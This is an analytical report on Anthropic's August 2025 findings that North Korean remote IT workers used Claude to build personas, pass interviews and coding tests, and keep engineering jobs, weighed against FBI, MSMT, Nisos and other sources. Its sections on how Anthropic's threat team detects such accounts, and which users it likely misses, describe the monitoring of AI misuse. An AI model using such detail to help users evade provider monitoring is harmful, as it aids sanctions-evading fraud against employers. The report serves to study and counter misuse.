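# North Korean remote IT workers and Claude: Anthropic's August 2025 findings

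## How North Korea's remote worker scheme operates

On 27 August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model Claude to get and keep remote engineering jobs at Western technology companies. Claude is a large language model, a program that writes prose and computer code in reply to typed requests. According to the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operatives seemed unable to code or write professional English without it.

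The scheme made money before Claude existed. North Korea relies on what governments call IT workers, North Koreans who hold remote technical jobs abroad under a false or stolen identity and send most of the pay to the state. The best picture of the scheme before AI models came into common use is *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022). The US Department of State, the US Department of the Treasury and the FBI issued this warning in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. By then North Korea had thousands of these workers, most of them in China and Russia, with smaller groups in Africa, Southeast Asia and North Korea itself. They built mobile apps, games, dating and gambling software and cryptocurrency exchanges. Most of this was ordinary programming for customers who did not know who they were paying.

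### From persona to salary

An IT worker first needs a persona, which is an invented or stolen identity with a matching work history and online profiles. In 2022, workers forged much of this by hand. They altered driver's licences, passports and diplomas in Photoshop, or paid a forger to put the worker's photograph next to a real person's details. Others paid a real freelancer for the use of an account on a job platform and worked through that person's computer by remote desktop, so that their logins came from a plausible computer and country. Workers listed small and mid-sized Western firms as past employers, sometimes using the names of actual staff and email addresses that closely resembled the firm's own.

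Some of the workers' methods for faking identities are simpler than forgery. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea now that the UN's expert panel has disbanded. Its report *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes online services that receive verification texts without a SIM card, and email aliases that let one inbox receive mail for many addresses. In late 2024 a single worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States, and used some of them to vouch for others.

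Workers then applied for jobs under the persona, usually in bulk. They bid for projects on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer, answered advertisements for remote jobs with light background checks, and approached people directly on LinkedIn or Discord. A record of finished jobs matters a lot on freelance platforms, so some workers built one by hiring themselves through a fake client account and paying with their own money. Once a real client showed interest, they tried to move the conversation elsewhere, writing "t3l3gm" for Telegram to get past the platform's filters. Workers who were hired often recommended colleagues for the next vacancy.

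Interviews were harder for the workers. The State Department, Treasury and FBI noted in 2022 that IT workers preferred text chat to video calls, and that teams often included someone proficient in English or Chinese. Managers also hired outsiders, most of them unaware that their employer was North Korean, to deal with customers when a North Korean might be found out. In a May 2024 notice, the FBI warned that people in the United States had attended virtual interviews and meetings for the workers. These helpers are called facilitators, people outside North Korea who provide the scheme with an identity or address, or appear in a worker's place. The FBI also advised employers to listen during interviews for background noise suggesting that the applicant was sitting among others doing similar work.

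Companies normally send new remote employees a laptop, so the scheme needs a physical address to receive it. The company posts the laptop to a facilitator, who connects it to a home internet line and installs remote desktop software. The IT worker, perhaps in a Chinese border city, then controls it from abroad while the employer sees an American connection. A home or office that keeps a number of these laptops running is called a laptop farm. Some facilitators post the laptop on to the worker instead. Others plug in a small device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet, as the FBI describes in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Laptop farms have become smaller and more numerous, so that one raid disrupts fewer jobs.

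North Korean IT workers do not always do the work themselves. They were already subcontracting to non-North Korean freelancers in 2022, and the FBI finds that they increasingly do so, usually hiring people in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries for a fraction of the salary. Subcontracting leaves them time for more jobs. One worker based in Laos was employed by at least three American companies in June 2024.

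Employers pay wages into a facilitator's bank account, through a payment service such as PayPal, Payoneer or Wise, or in cryptocurrency. The money then moves quickly to apparently unrelated people in other countries, especially China. The MSMT traced nearly $4 million in card payments during late 2023 to a North Korean bank official in the Chinese city of Shenyang, who was moving money for several other North Koreans, including an IT worker.

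Workers keep little of what they earn. Each team's manager is responsible for meeting a monthly quota of at least $10,000 per worker. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue. According to the MSMT, half typically goes to the organisation that runs the team, at least another 5 to 10 per cent to the government, and further cuts to partners and superiors, so the worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent. The two accounts roughly agree on the worker's share but agree less on the state's, since some of what partners take presumably never reaches Pyongyang. Security agents watch many of the workers abroad, and the three US agencies consider some of them victims of forced labour.

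### The Arizona laptop farm

Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona, hosted North Korean IT workers' computers in her home from October 2020 to October 2023, according to court documents reported in Schneier on Security's *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (2025). The operation reached 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, using the stolen identities of 68 people in the United States, and brought in more than $17 million. The IRS, which investigated the case with the FBI, published these totals in *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

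The employers included a top-five television network, a Silicon Valley technology company, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. The workers targeted some of them deliberately, keeping a collection of job postings from companies they wanted to join. They also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success. Chapman labelled each laptop with the company and identity associated with it, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received wages by direct deposit, forged payroll cheques and sent the proceeds overseas. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023.

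Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025. On 24 July, about a month before Anthropic published its findings, a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 meant for the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, which according to Fortune (2025) was what she had charged for her help. Her fee was about 1 per cent of the scheme's takings.

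The scheme did not need AI to get into Fortune 500 companies. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two years into the Arizona farm's operation, and Anthropic first offered Claude to the public in March 2023. For most of the time the farm ran, the people it served had no capable AI model to write their code or emails. The IRS gives only totals, so some of the $17 million may date from 2023, when early models could have helped a little.

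Many of those jobs were probably part-time or ended within months. Spread over 311 businesses, $17 million comes to about $55,000 each. In a second case, the U.S. Department of Justice counted more than $5 million from more than 100 companies, or roughly $50,000 each, in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. A full-time software developer in the United States usually earns well over either amount in a year.

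### How North Korea selected and trained its workers

North Korea spends years preparing people for this programming work, and selection starts at secondary school. According to the State Department, Treasury and FBI, recruiters look for talented pupils at schools such as Kumsong Academy and Kumsong Middle School Number 1, and only the top students get into the elite science and technology programmes. About 30,000 students study computing and communications at the top universities, which include Kim Chaek University of Technology, Kim Il Sung University and Pyongyang University of Science and Technology. By 2019, 37 universities had reportedly set up 85 programmes in advanced science and technology, and every province had opened at least one new secondary school for promising students.

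After university, graduates went on to regional IT research centres inside North Korea, and some trained in East Africa, Southeast Asia or South Asia. Teams also taught their own recruits. The MSMT found that in Laos, a defence ministry front company called Chonsurim rotated its staff in stages, and experienced workers trained newcomers in programming and English before leaving. Anthropic describes this long preparation as a training bottleneck, because the state could deploy only as many workers as it could train. Still, the pool of thirty thousand students was more than nine times the MSMT's highest count of active IT workers, though many graduates presumably go to the hacking units, the weapons programme or ordinary jobs at home.

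Chonsurim workers had uneven results. One lost a contract with an American cryptocurrency company soon after starting in October 2021, after missing the project's milestones. Another earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer between August 2022 and July 2023. Chonsurim developers worked for an American maker of customer-management software for eight years, until November 2024, which probably required real ability.

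North Korea's remote IT workers are trained mainly as programmers and are not necessarily skilled at theft. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, criticises the MSMT for blurring the distinction between these workers and the country's hackers. One of its examples is the 2024 theft of $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from the online game Munchables. The culprits, who may have been IT workers, knew the game's code well enough to take the money but then struggled to move it. The two groups do overlap, since workers have passed their access to hackers and some have extorted former employers, but the workers' main business is earning wages.

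### How large the scheme is

Outsiders have no reliable figure for those wages. The MSMT estimates revenue in 2024 at $350 million to $800 million, slightly less than the year before. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave a figure of "nearly $800 million in 2024" in its March 2026 announcement of new sanctions, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The United States belongs to the MSMT, so this looks like the top of the group's range rather than a separate estimate. Fortune reported up to $600 million a year, and Anthropic, citing the FBI, wrote only of hundreds of millions annually.

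Estimates of the number of workers vary even more. In 2023 the UN's expert panel thought there might be between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers abroad. For early 2025 the MSMT gives what it calls conservative figures of 1,000 to 2,000 abroad, mostly in China, and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea. It also expected Russia to take in 350 to 1,800 more during 2025, some of them on student visas.

The MSMT's earnings, headcount and revenue figures are hard to reconcile. It gives average earnings abroad as $10,000 a month and thinks workers inside North Korea may earn about the same. At that rate, its headcount implies total earnings of $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of its revenue range. To make $800 million, North Korea would need around 6,700 workers, more than twice the highest count. 38 North reads the MSMT's typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000 a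 month, which widens the gap.

The gap may exist because the headcount is too low or because a few top earners, who can bring in $100,000 a month, raise the average. But the accounts of one whole delegation in Laos suggest lower earnings. It probably took in between about $40,000 and somewhat over $100,000 a month from March 2023 to June 2024, which is what four to ten average workers would earn. The Treasury's number is better read as an upper limit than as a best estimate.

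### Why the payments breach sanctions

The UN and the United States have imposed sanctions on North Korea largely because of its nuclear and missile programmes. Paying a North Korean IT worker can break these sanctions in two ways, the first of which concerns employment. Security Council Resolution 2375, from 2017, bars countries from giving North Koreans work permits unless a UN committee approves. Resolution 2397, from the same year, required countries to send home, by December 2019, North Koreans earning income on their territory.

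Most North Korean IT workers answer to bodies such as the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the missile programme. An employer that believes it has hired a developer in Arizona may therefore be sending part of each month's salary to an arms ministry. UN members must freeze the department's assets, and US law separately blocks the property of the North Korean government and its ruling party.

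## What Anthropic saw the operatives do with Claude

The case study on North Korea takes up four pages of a longer report by Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates serious misuse of Claude. Most of what outsiders know about these operatives' use of Claude comes from those pages, plus a video and some press remarks by team members. The team could see activity on Anthropic's platform but couldn't directly observe the interviews, employers or wages, so the case study is a better source on what the operatives asked for than on what they gained from it.

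### How Anthropic found the accounts

Anthropic first found the operatives' accounts through recent public reporting on the scheme, then found more through private intelligence-sharing agreements with partners.

In Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime* (2025), members of the team say they needed this outside help because only about 10 per cent of what they saw looked suspicious. The rest were requests that millions of honest people also make, such as help with ordinary programming or an explanation of what a cupcake is. The team therefore also relies on indicators, traces such as an IP address, email address or domain that link an account to a known operation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in North Korea, so the operatives hid their location with a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another country. Governments and security companies track the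 infrastructure that North Koreans use to reach Western sites, and Anthropic can check its accounts against their findings.

This method is most likely to catch workers whose addresses or emails investigators had already exposed, and to miss those who hid their activity well. The more careful workers may also be better programmers or write better English. Anthropic does not estimate how many workers it missed or how many innocent users it may have misidentified.

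Anthropic's threat intelligence team created the many sample requests in the case study, according to a caption in Anthropic's announcement of the report. Anthropic labels each one "simulated", and none is a quotation from the logs. They are probably close to real requests, because in the video team members describe two of them, about a picnic and a smiley, as things operatives had actually asked. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the spelling mistakes and broken grammar come from the operatives or from the team, so the samples are poor evidence of how well the operatives wrote English.

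### Building a persona

Anthropic divides the operation into four phases, starting with the false identity. Operatives asked Claude for professional backgrounds, technical portfolios, project histories and a consistent career story. They also looked up cultural references that the persona ought to know.

The simulated prompts illustrate how little some operatives knew about the lives they were inventing. In one, the user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez suggests and which country the University of Technology Sydney is in, then asks for a sample home address in Greater Sydney and an Australian phone number. In another, the user asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science. In a longer one, the user lists a master's degree from Manchester, dated 2009 to 2013, and asks for a summary of the applicant's past job that fits the advertised post, including experience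 with start-ups and clients. The user wants simple English without "AI terms and verbs", presumably so that a recruiter won't recognise a chatbot's style.

The operatives used Claude for research and writing. Anthropic mentions no forged passports or altered photographs in this case, so operatives who needed those must have made or bought them some other way.

### Applying and interviewing

Once the persona was ready, operatives used Claude to tailor its CV to each job description and write cover letters. Tailoring an application by hand takes much longer than writing a generic one, which matters to people who apply in bulk. In one simulated prompt, the user asks for a state-by-state breakdown of fully remote web development jobs in the United States by programming language, which would help an operative choose the next persona's skills. In another, the user attaches a PDF and requests a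 letter of interest for a government position.

The operatives used Claude to prepare for interviews, through mock interviews, coaching and suggested answers. In one sample prompt, the user asks Claude to explain a hard situation and how to handle it, a standard question for job applicants. In another, the user pastes in a message from a client looking for developers who know the XRP Ledger, a cryptocurrency network, and asks for the best way to respond. The client wants an hourly rate and a short account of the applicant's experience.

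Anthropic also lists real-time help during coding assessments, the tests in which an applicant writes a program to a deadline. This may be the most important use in this phase, since employers use these tests to judge whether an applicant can do the work. The case study covers it in a single line. None of the sample prompts shows it, and Anthropic does not explain how operatives did it. The simplest way would be to copy the question into Claude in another window and type out the answer. In its announcement, Anthropic goes a little further and states that operatives used Claude to complete technical and coding assessments. Anthropic does not distinguish in either document between take-home tests and tests an interviewer watches live, which would be much harder to cheat on.

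### Keeping the job

Anthropic estimates that about 80 per cent of the operatives' Claude use was consistent with active employment. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that once operatives get a job, they mostly use Claude to keep it (Field, *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, 2025).

Keeping the job meant delivering code, responding to colleagues' comments on it and taking part in team conversations. According to the video, operatives often put the whole project plan from their manager into Claude and asked how to get started. The simulated prompts are mostly about smaller tasks. One is "how to check go installed?", meaning whether the programming language Go is on the user's computer. Another is a question about what a database address means. The address points to a database on the user's own machine, with the username and password both left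 as "postgres", and a developer who works with databases would normally recognise it at once. Other prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and a request to explain the code for a settings page. One request, about running Kafka (which passes data between programs) on Kubernetes (which manages software across many machines), is something competent engineers also need help with.

Anthropic writes that operatives also relied on Claude for help in dealing with colleagues, including professional emails, technical explanations in English and the norms of a Western workplace. One simulated user asks what a smiley made of punctuation marks means, and another asks about a message mentioning the first picnic of the season. In the video, a team member recalls someone asking what a muffin is, and then how it differs from a cupcake.

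Claude's answers were apparently good enough to satisfy the operatives' employers. When asked whether the workers did anything economically useful for these companies, the team members said they thought so, because otherwise the companies would fire them. They added that employers sometimes regard such workers as high performers, and that one person or several may be doing the job. This reasoning is sensible, but the case study contains no testimony from employers. Anthropic states that the work satisfied them but doesn't describe how it knows.

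### Earning revenue

Unlike for the earlier phases, Anthropic names nothing that operatives asked Claude to do in the last phase. It describes no requests about moving wages, opening accounts or converting cryptocurrency. It cites the FBI's estimate of the scheme's revenue and infers that each operative can now "likely" hold several jobs at once, which it says would have been impossible without AI.

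The inference is plausible and has some outside support. Okta, which sells login and identity software, studied the online services used by people whom US authorities and other trusted parties had identified as North Korean agents. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (Okta, 2025), published four months before Anthropic's report, found that generative AI tools helped workers keep several jobs at once. Some tools managed messages for many personas and their phone accounts. But "impossible" is too strong, because workers were already making time for more jobs by subcontracting.

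In the video, team members discuss pay only in general terms. They say that operatives are getting well-paid jobs as AI developers and programmers, and one team member wonders whether operatives used to take lower-paid work such as call-centre jobs. That guess fits badly with the programming work that the US government described in 2022.

### What the percentages measure

Anthropic includes one table of figures, which divides the operatives' use of Claude into four categories.

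| Category | Share of activity | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | The parts of a website or app that users see, built with tools such as React, Vue and Angular |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general programming and algorithms |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching and suggested answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Programs that run on servers, and the interfaces that connect them |

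Ninety per cent of the activity was therefore programming of some kind. This is the best evidence in the case study that operatives used Claude mainly for technical work, and it fits the estimate that they used it mostly after being hired.

The four categories add up to 100 per cent, but none covers workplace messages or building a persona, so Anthropic either counted those requests under one of the four or left them out. In the video, the team members describe the suspicious 10 per cent as interview fraud, including fake CVs as well as answers to interview questions, so Anthropic probably counted at least some persona work as interview preparation. There is no similar clue for workplace messages. Anthropic supports its claims about how operatives communicated at work with examples, which don't show how often such requests came up.

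The sample prompts also give a misleading picture of the technical work. Go, Kafka and the database address belong mainly to server-side programming, which accounts for 3 per cent of the table. Only the settings page is clearly frontend work, which accounts for 61 per cent. The team seems to have chosen striking examples rather than typical ones, which is reasonable in a public report.

The 80 per cent estimate is separate from the table and doesn't quite match it. If 90 per cent of use was programming and 80 per cent was consistent with a job, roughly a tenth of all use may have been programming for another purpose, such as practice projects, portfolio pieces or coding tests. Hiring tests often include algorithm puzzles, and Anthropic classes algorithms as general programming. The team may also have calculated the two figures differently, in which case the gap may mean nothing.

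The phrase "consistent with" is also cautious. A request to build a web page looks much the same whether the page is for an employer, a freelance client or a fake portfolio. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures the share of use, not the share of operatives who have jobs. If one employed operative sends Claude 80 requests a day and 20 who are looking for work send one each, 80 per cent of use comes from active employment, but only one operative in 21 has a job.

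### What Anthropic left out

The case study mentions "a large number of accounts" but doesn't give a figure. It doesn't name or count the employers. It also doesn't specify when the activity began or ended, what any individual worker was paid, which Claude models the operatives used, or whether they worked in the ordinary chat window or a specialised coding tool. Anthropic doesn't explain how it produced its percentages. "Activity" could mean messages, conversations or something else, and the percentages depend on which, because building a web page might take dozens of messages while asking about a smiley takes one.

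Anthropic does publish such details in other cases. In the same August 2025 report, it says that a different North Korean group, which uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers, had four accounts, all created on 22 October 2024. It also says that a Russian-speaking malware developer used Claude through the chat site, the programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic counts 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units and names Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 as the models that a bird flu researcher used.

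Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some details about the IT workers. Naming employers would embarrass the victims, and describing the accounts too closely could help operatives avoid detection. But these reasons don't explain why Anthropic left out its counting method.

The missing dates and model names are probably the most serious gap. Claude became far better at programming between its first release and August 2025. Someone who kept an engineering job for a year with an early model's help would have had to catch and fix many of its mistakes, while someone using a mid-2025 model could have relied on it much more. Without dates, readers can't tell which of these Anthropic saw. Nor can they tell how long anyone stayed employed, which would help show whether the work satisfied employers.

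### Who found the Fortune 500 jobs

Anthropic describes its best-known finding differently in two texts published the same day. In the full report, it writes that operatives were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies "(according to public reporting)". In the announcement, it omits that qualification and says it "discovered" that operatives had been using Claude to get and keep jobs at US Fortune 500 technology companies.

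Field wrote in The Verge that Claude had helped North Korean workers get jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and Semafor, in *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025), reported this as something Anthropic had discovered. The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1201*, lists Fortune 500 technology companies among those that the misuse allegedly harmed. In the video, a team member who is asked about Fortune 500 companies makes the weaker claim that the workers are "targeting all the way up to Fortune 500", along with start-ups and medium-sized firms.

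The full report's wording is safer to rely on because it is more specific about where the information came from. But it leaves open whether the workers in the public reporting were the Claude users. North Koreans were getting jobs at Fortune 500 companies through the Arizona laptop farm before Claude was on sale, so press coverage of such jobs could easily describe workers who never used it. Anthropic doesn't identify the reporting it relied on or connect any Claude account to a job at a particular company.

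## Whether AI removed the need for trained workers

Anthropic concludes from these accounts that training no longer limits how many IT workers North Korea can field, so the scheme can expand. These workers used to need years of specialised training, and North Korea could deploy only as many as it could train. People without those skills now use AI to pass interviews and keep engineering jobs.

Anthropic states more confidently in its announcement than in its full report that AI removed the training bottleneck. In the report, Anthropic writes that long training "likely created a bottleneck" and that Claude and other models have "effectively removed" it. In the announcement, it omits "likely", calls training capacity "a major bottleneck" and writes that AI "has eliminated this constraint".

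Anthropic offers no evidence that a shortage of trained people limited the scheme. It cites years of study at two universities, which shows that training was slow, but slow training can still produce more people than the scheme needs. North Korea had far more computing students than active IT workers, so it may have had plenty of programmers to choose from.

Anthropic's description of the operatives' skill also varies within the full report. Anthropic first writes that they "appear unable" to do basic technical tasks, then that they show "complete dependency" on AI, and later that they "cannot independently write basic code". In the same discussion, it writes only of "limited technical skills". This last description is the easiest to believe, since many employees use AI to do work slightly above their level. It would be much more surprising for someone with no skill to hold a full-time engineering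 job.

### From questions to skill

Anthropic could see what operatives asked Claude, but not what they could have done without it. Competent programmers often ask basic questions about a language they are learning or a tool they haven't used for a year, and they hand over work they could do themselves to save time. Requests for finished code could therefore come from a beginner or from an expert busy with three jobs.

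The accounts Anthropic caught probably also over-represent less skilled workers, and there is no comparison group. If honest freelance web developers ask how to check whether Go is installed about as often as the operatives did, the question is very weak evidence that the operatives lacked skill.

The best evidence for Anthropic's view is how elementary some of the questions were. A user who asks how to develop a project they already have seems confused rather than rushed. Anthropic also writes that operatives couldn't build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance. This is stronger evidence than the question about a database address, because most of the operatives' work was on frontends. If a user never builds or fixes a component alone over several months, that is good evidence that they lack the skill. Anthropic's team may well have seen such patterns in the logs, but it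 published only its conclusion and some simulated prompts.

### How much coding skill Claude users need

Ten months later, Anthropic published research on how much a programming background matters to ordinary users. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the user's likely occupation and whether the session succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. For at least partial success, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent.

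These results considerably strengthen Anthropic's case. If accountants and lawyers get working code nearly as often as software engineers do, years of programming training can't be essential. But many of those accountants and lawyers understood the problem they were trying to solve. The researchers rated expertise in the particular task separately, and it made a much bigger difference than occupation did.

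| Outcome | Novices at the task | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (top rating only) |
| Gave up with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

An operative who doesn't know how to start on a project would presumably rate as a novice, and would often get stuck during the long series of tasks that make up a job. Still, novices got at least part of what they wanted in most sessions, and an employee has a manager to plan the work and colleagues to catch mistakes. That might be enough for the operative to keep the job for a few months.

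Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and becoming an expert added little. A short course might therefore replace much of a long one, which suggests that AI shortens the training North Korea needs but does not eliminate it. But the comparison with the operatives is loose, because the sessions took place after Anthropic's case study and the researchers could not tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

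### An untrained recruit

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes one recruit's first weeks on a North Korean team. McKenzie, a researcher, used deception to join the team and received invitations to two of its workspaces on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The recruit, who went by Jasmine Bell, had no technical skills and had never attended a job interview. Within days the team gave her a persona, a quota of online accounts to build and an interview with a client's chief executive. Team members used ChatGPT to write the persona's biography, including a university, a home address and a timed five-minute introduction.

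Jasmine was a caller, an operative chosen for spoken English who attends interviews and meetings while others do the technical work. She introduced herself as "a new female dev" and later corrected herself. The team could have an untrained person meet a client because operatives already working for that client did the programming. Her case sounds like the change Anthropic described, but this arrangement doesn't require AI to write any code.

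Callers also make Claude's logs harder to interpret, because Anthropic sees accounts and several people may share one. If callers use a team's account, some of the questions that show confusion may come from people nobody expected to program. This can't explain most of the activity, since 90 per cent of it was programming.

The team's developers also overstated their skills. Two of them billed for work on Okta and Auth0, which manage logins, although one told colleagues he had no Auth0 experience. Good programmers often learn a product on the job, so this is weak evidence that he couldn't program. The workspace the team shared with its American facilitator dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released, so the operation probably began without AI.

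McKenzie watched one team with nine active operatives, and others may work differently. But the division of labour isn't unique to that team. In *Smile, You're on Camera! Part 2*, Eldritch and García Pérez, who hired suspected operatives into a fake cryptocurrency start-up, list stand-in interviewees and "ghost developers" among the scheme's usual methods.

### Many interviews and few offers

Nisos, which sells hiring-fraud investigations, followed another team after a suspected operative applied to Nisos itself in June 2025. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the candidate's eyes moved as if following text on a screen. When interviewers asked about a hurricane they had invented, the candidate reported a little rain and wind. Nisos then worked with law enforcement and used the operative as an unwitting source for several months.

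*Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* (Nisos, 2026) describes 22 operatives who made at least 166,893 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers. In some interviews, they read ChatGPT's answers from a transparent overlay while keeping eye contact. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by Recorded Future, describes another group whose members often repeated ChatGPT's answers word for word.

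Nisos reports that 0.35 per cent of applications led to an offer, but that is the percentage of interviews that did. About 0.05 per cent of applications led to an offer, or one in every 2,200. Each operative averaged some 25 interviews a week, probably including short screening calls, and received three or four offers in about nine months.

AI did not make these operatives very convincing in any single interview, and it probably helped more by making it easier to apply again. But employers may have rejected them over their documents or preferred someone else, and Nisos has no figures from before AI for comparison. Easier applications also help skilled workers as much as unskilled ones, so the number of applications doesn't show that training has stopped mattering.

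Once hired, some operatives did the work themselves. Others attended the meetings but paid an outsider to do the work, according to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*. These payments suggest that AI could not do the whole job, unless the operatives were mainly short of time.

### Okta's and CrowdStrike's evidence

Okta had already reached a similar conclusion, writing that AI tools enabled "minimally skilled" workers to keep software jobs long enough to earn money for the state. But its login data showed only which services people signed in to, not what they did there or how skilled they were, and it presents its account of how they used the services as a hypothesis. Okta also saw candidates signing in to free courses on programming languages and AI tools, so some workers were still training, if only briefly and for a particular job. The company has a commercial interest too, since it writes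 that the research led to new features in its products.

The most widely quoted figures come from the security company CrowdStrike (2025), which reported that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in twelve months by using AI at every stage of hiring and employment. This was a 220 per cent increase, so the previous year's figure was about 100. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, presented the increase as growth in the number of companies that had hired North Koreans.

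The figure covers only incidents that CrowdStrike investigated, as CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike investigated 320 North Korean IT worker cases in the past year* makes clear. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) draws on data from the company's own customers, to whom it sells protection against this fraud. Its caseload can grow because it gains customers, or because employers start looking for a fraud they have read about.

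Some of the growth is probably real. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says the group's activity doubled year on year, and better detection may not explain two steep rises. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that the scheme earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, even though chatbots were improving quickly. Neither source separates the effect of AI from other causes.

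The scheme has also spread to other kinds of work. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes cases from the security company Huntress, including a suspected North Korean in a sales and marketing job. That worker may have had little technical training, as Anthropic's argument would predict, or may have been a programmer looking for a less wary employer. Other investigators still describe a trained workforce. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* refers to "thousands of skilled IT professionals", and in October 2026 the FBI wrote of North Korea's "nationwide technical talent".

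### Buying skill from other people

North Korean teams can also pay others to do what they can't. The FBI finds that they subcontract work and hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for as many jobs as possible and attend interviews in a worker's place. Some teams subcontract entire jobs.

North Korean teams were hiring outside programmers before ChatGPT, which weakens the idea that training ever set a strict limit. AI may well raise profits because it is cheaper than a freelancer and less likely to expose the scheme, but it replaces help the scheme could already buy.

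Subcontracting is still increasing, although AI models are far better at programming than they were in 2022. The FBI says the workers increasingly use paid helpers to avoid detection, counter law enforcement and hold more jobs at once, and it doesn't list a lack of skill as a reason.

### Why more workers may not mean more jobs

Each remote job requires a worker, an identity that passes the employer's checks and somewhere to keep the work laptop. The scarcest of these three limits how many jobs the operation can hold.

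In this invented example, a scheme has 100 trained workers who can each do one job, 150 usable identities that are each good for one job, and 30 laptop hosts who can each keep four laptops, enough for 120 jobs. The number of workers limits the scheme to 100 jobs. AI then allows it to add 100 people with little training.

| Situation | Jobs workers can do | Usable identities | Laptop places | Jobs filled |
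|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| AI doubles the workforce | 200 | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Police then close 10 of the 30 hosts | 200 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| The scheme rebuilds to 50 hosts | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 |

Doubling the workforce adds only 20 jobs, because laptop places become the limit. After the police raids, the scheme fills fewer jobs than before AI, despite having twice as many workers. When it finds more hosts, identities become the limit. If laptop places had been the tightest limit from the start, the extra workers would have added no jobs.

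In practice, the limits are less separate than in the example, because AI also helps with personas and money from extra jobs can pay for more hosts. The example also assumes that employers will hire everyone the scheme puts forward, which the Nisos figures contradict.

People in the United States seem to be scarce. McKenzie found a workbook with roughly 1,200 identities in preparation, but the real personal details of only three American women. Operatives in the other team paid $20 to $200 for each item of identity information, according to Nisos, while an American who acted as the employee probably took half the salary. Christina Chapman charged about 1 per cent of the takings for running the Arizona laptop farm. She did less for the money, but half a salary is a high price if willing Americans are easy to find. The FBI adds that teams pay Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints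 and take urine tests, and a chatbot can't do the last two.

Law enforcement has made hosts harder to keep. The Hacker News' *U.S. Shuts Down Over 40 Laptop Farms* (2026) reports the seizure of about 187 computers, or fewer than five per farm, whereas Chapman's house held more than 90. The scheme now needs many more hosts for the same number of laptops. A CrowdStrike executive told Gerut that the American crackdown was pushing workers towards jobs in Europe, which makes sense if laptop hosts limit the number of American jobs. But Mascellino reports that only about half of the 40 or so devices Nisos found on one farm's network were in active use, which is some evidence against that limit. The idle devices could be spare capacity or left over from lost jobs.

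### Several jobs at once

The Arizona farm is a test of Anthropic's claim that holding several jobs at once was impossible without AI, because the farm ran mostly before capable chatbots existed. According to Gerut, it helped workers get more than four jobs per stolen identity. This doesn't prove that one person held several jobs at once, since some of the jobs may have followed one another and different workers may have shared an identity. Group-IB, another security company, traced a group that reused the same accounts and documents across several personas, with activity going back to at least 2021. Workers were therefore probably using several identities before ChatGPT, though they may not have held a job under each one.

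Since then, researchers have reported modest numbers of jobs and personas per worker. CrowdStrike found workers holding three or four jobs at once, according to CyberScoop, and Nisos found operatives running one to four personas each. A worker in 2022 with a few small freelance projects could plausibly have managed as many. AI surely makes it easier to answer three sets of colleagues in good English, but Anthropic gives no earlier figures to show that workers couldn't do so before.

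### What would show a real increase

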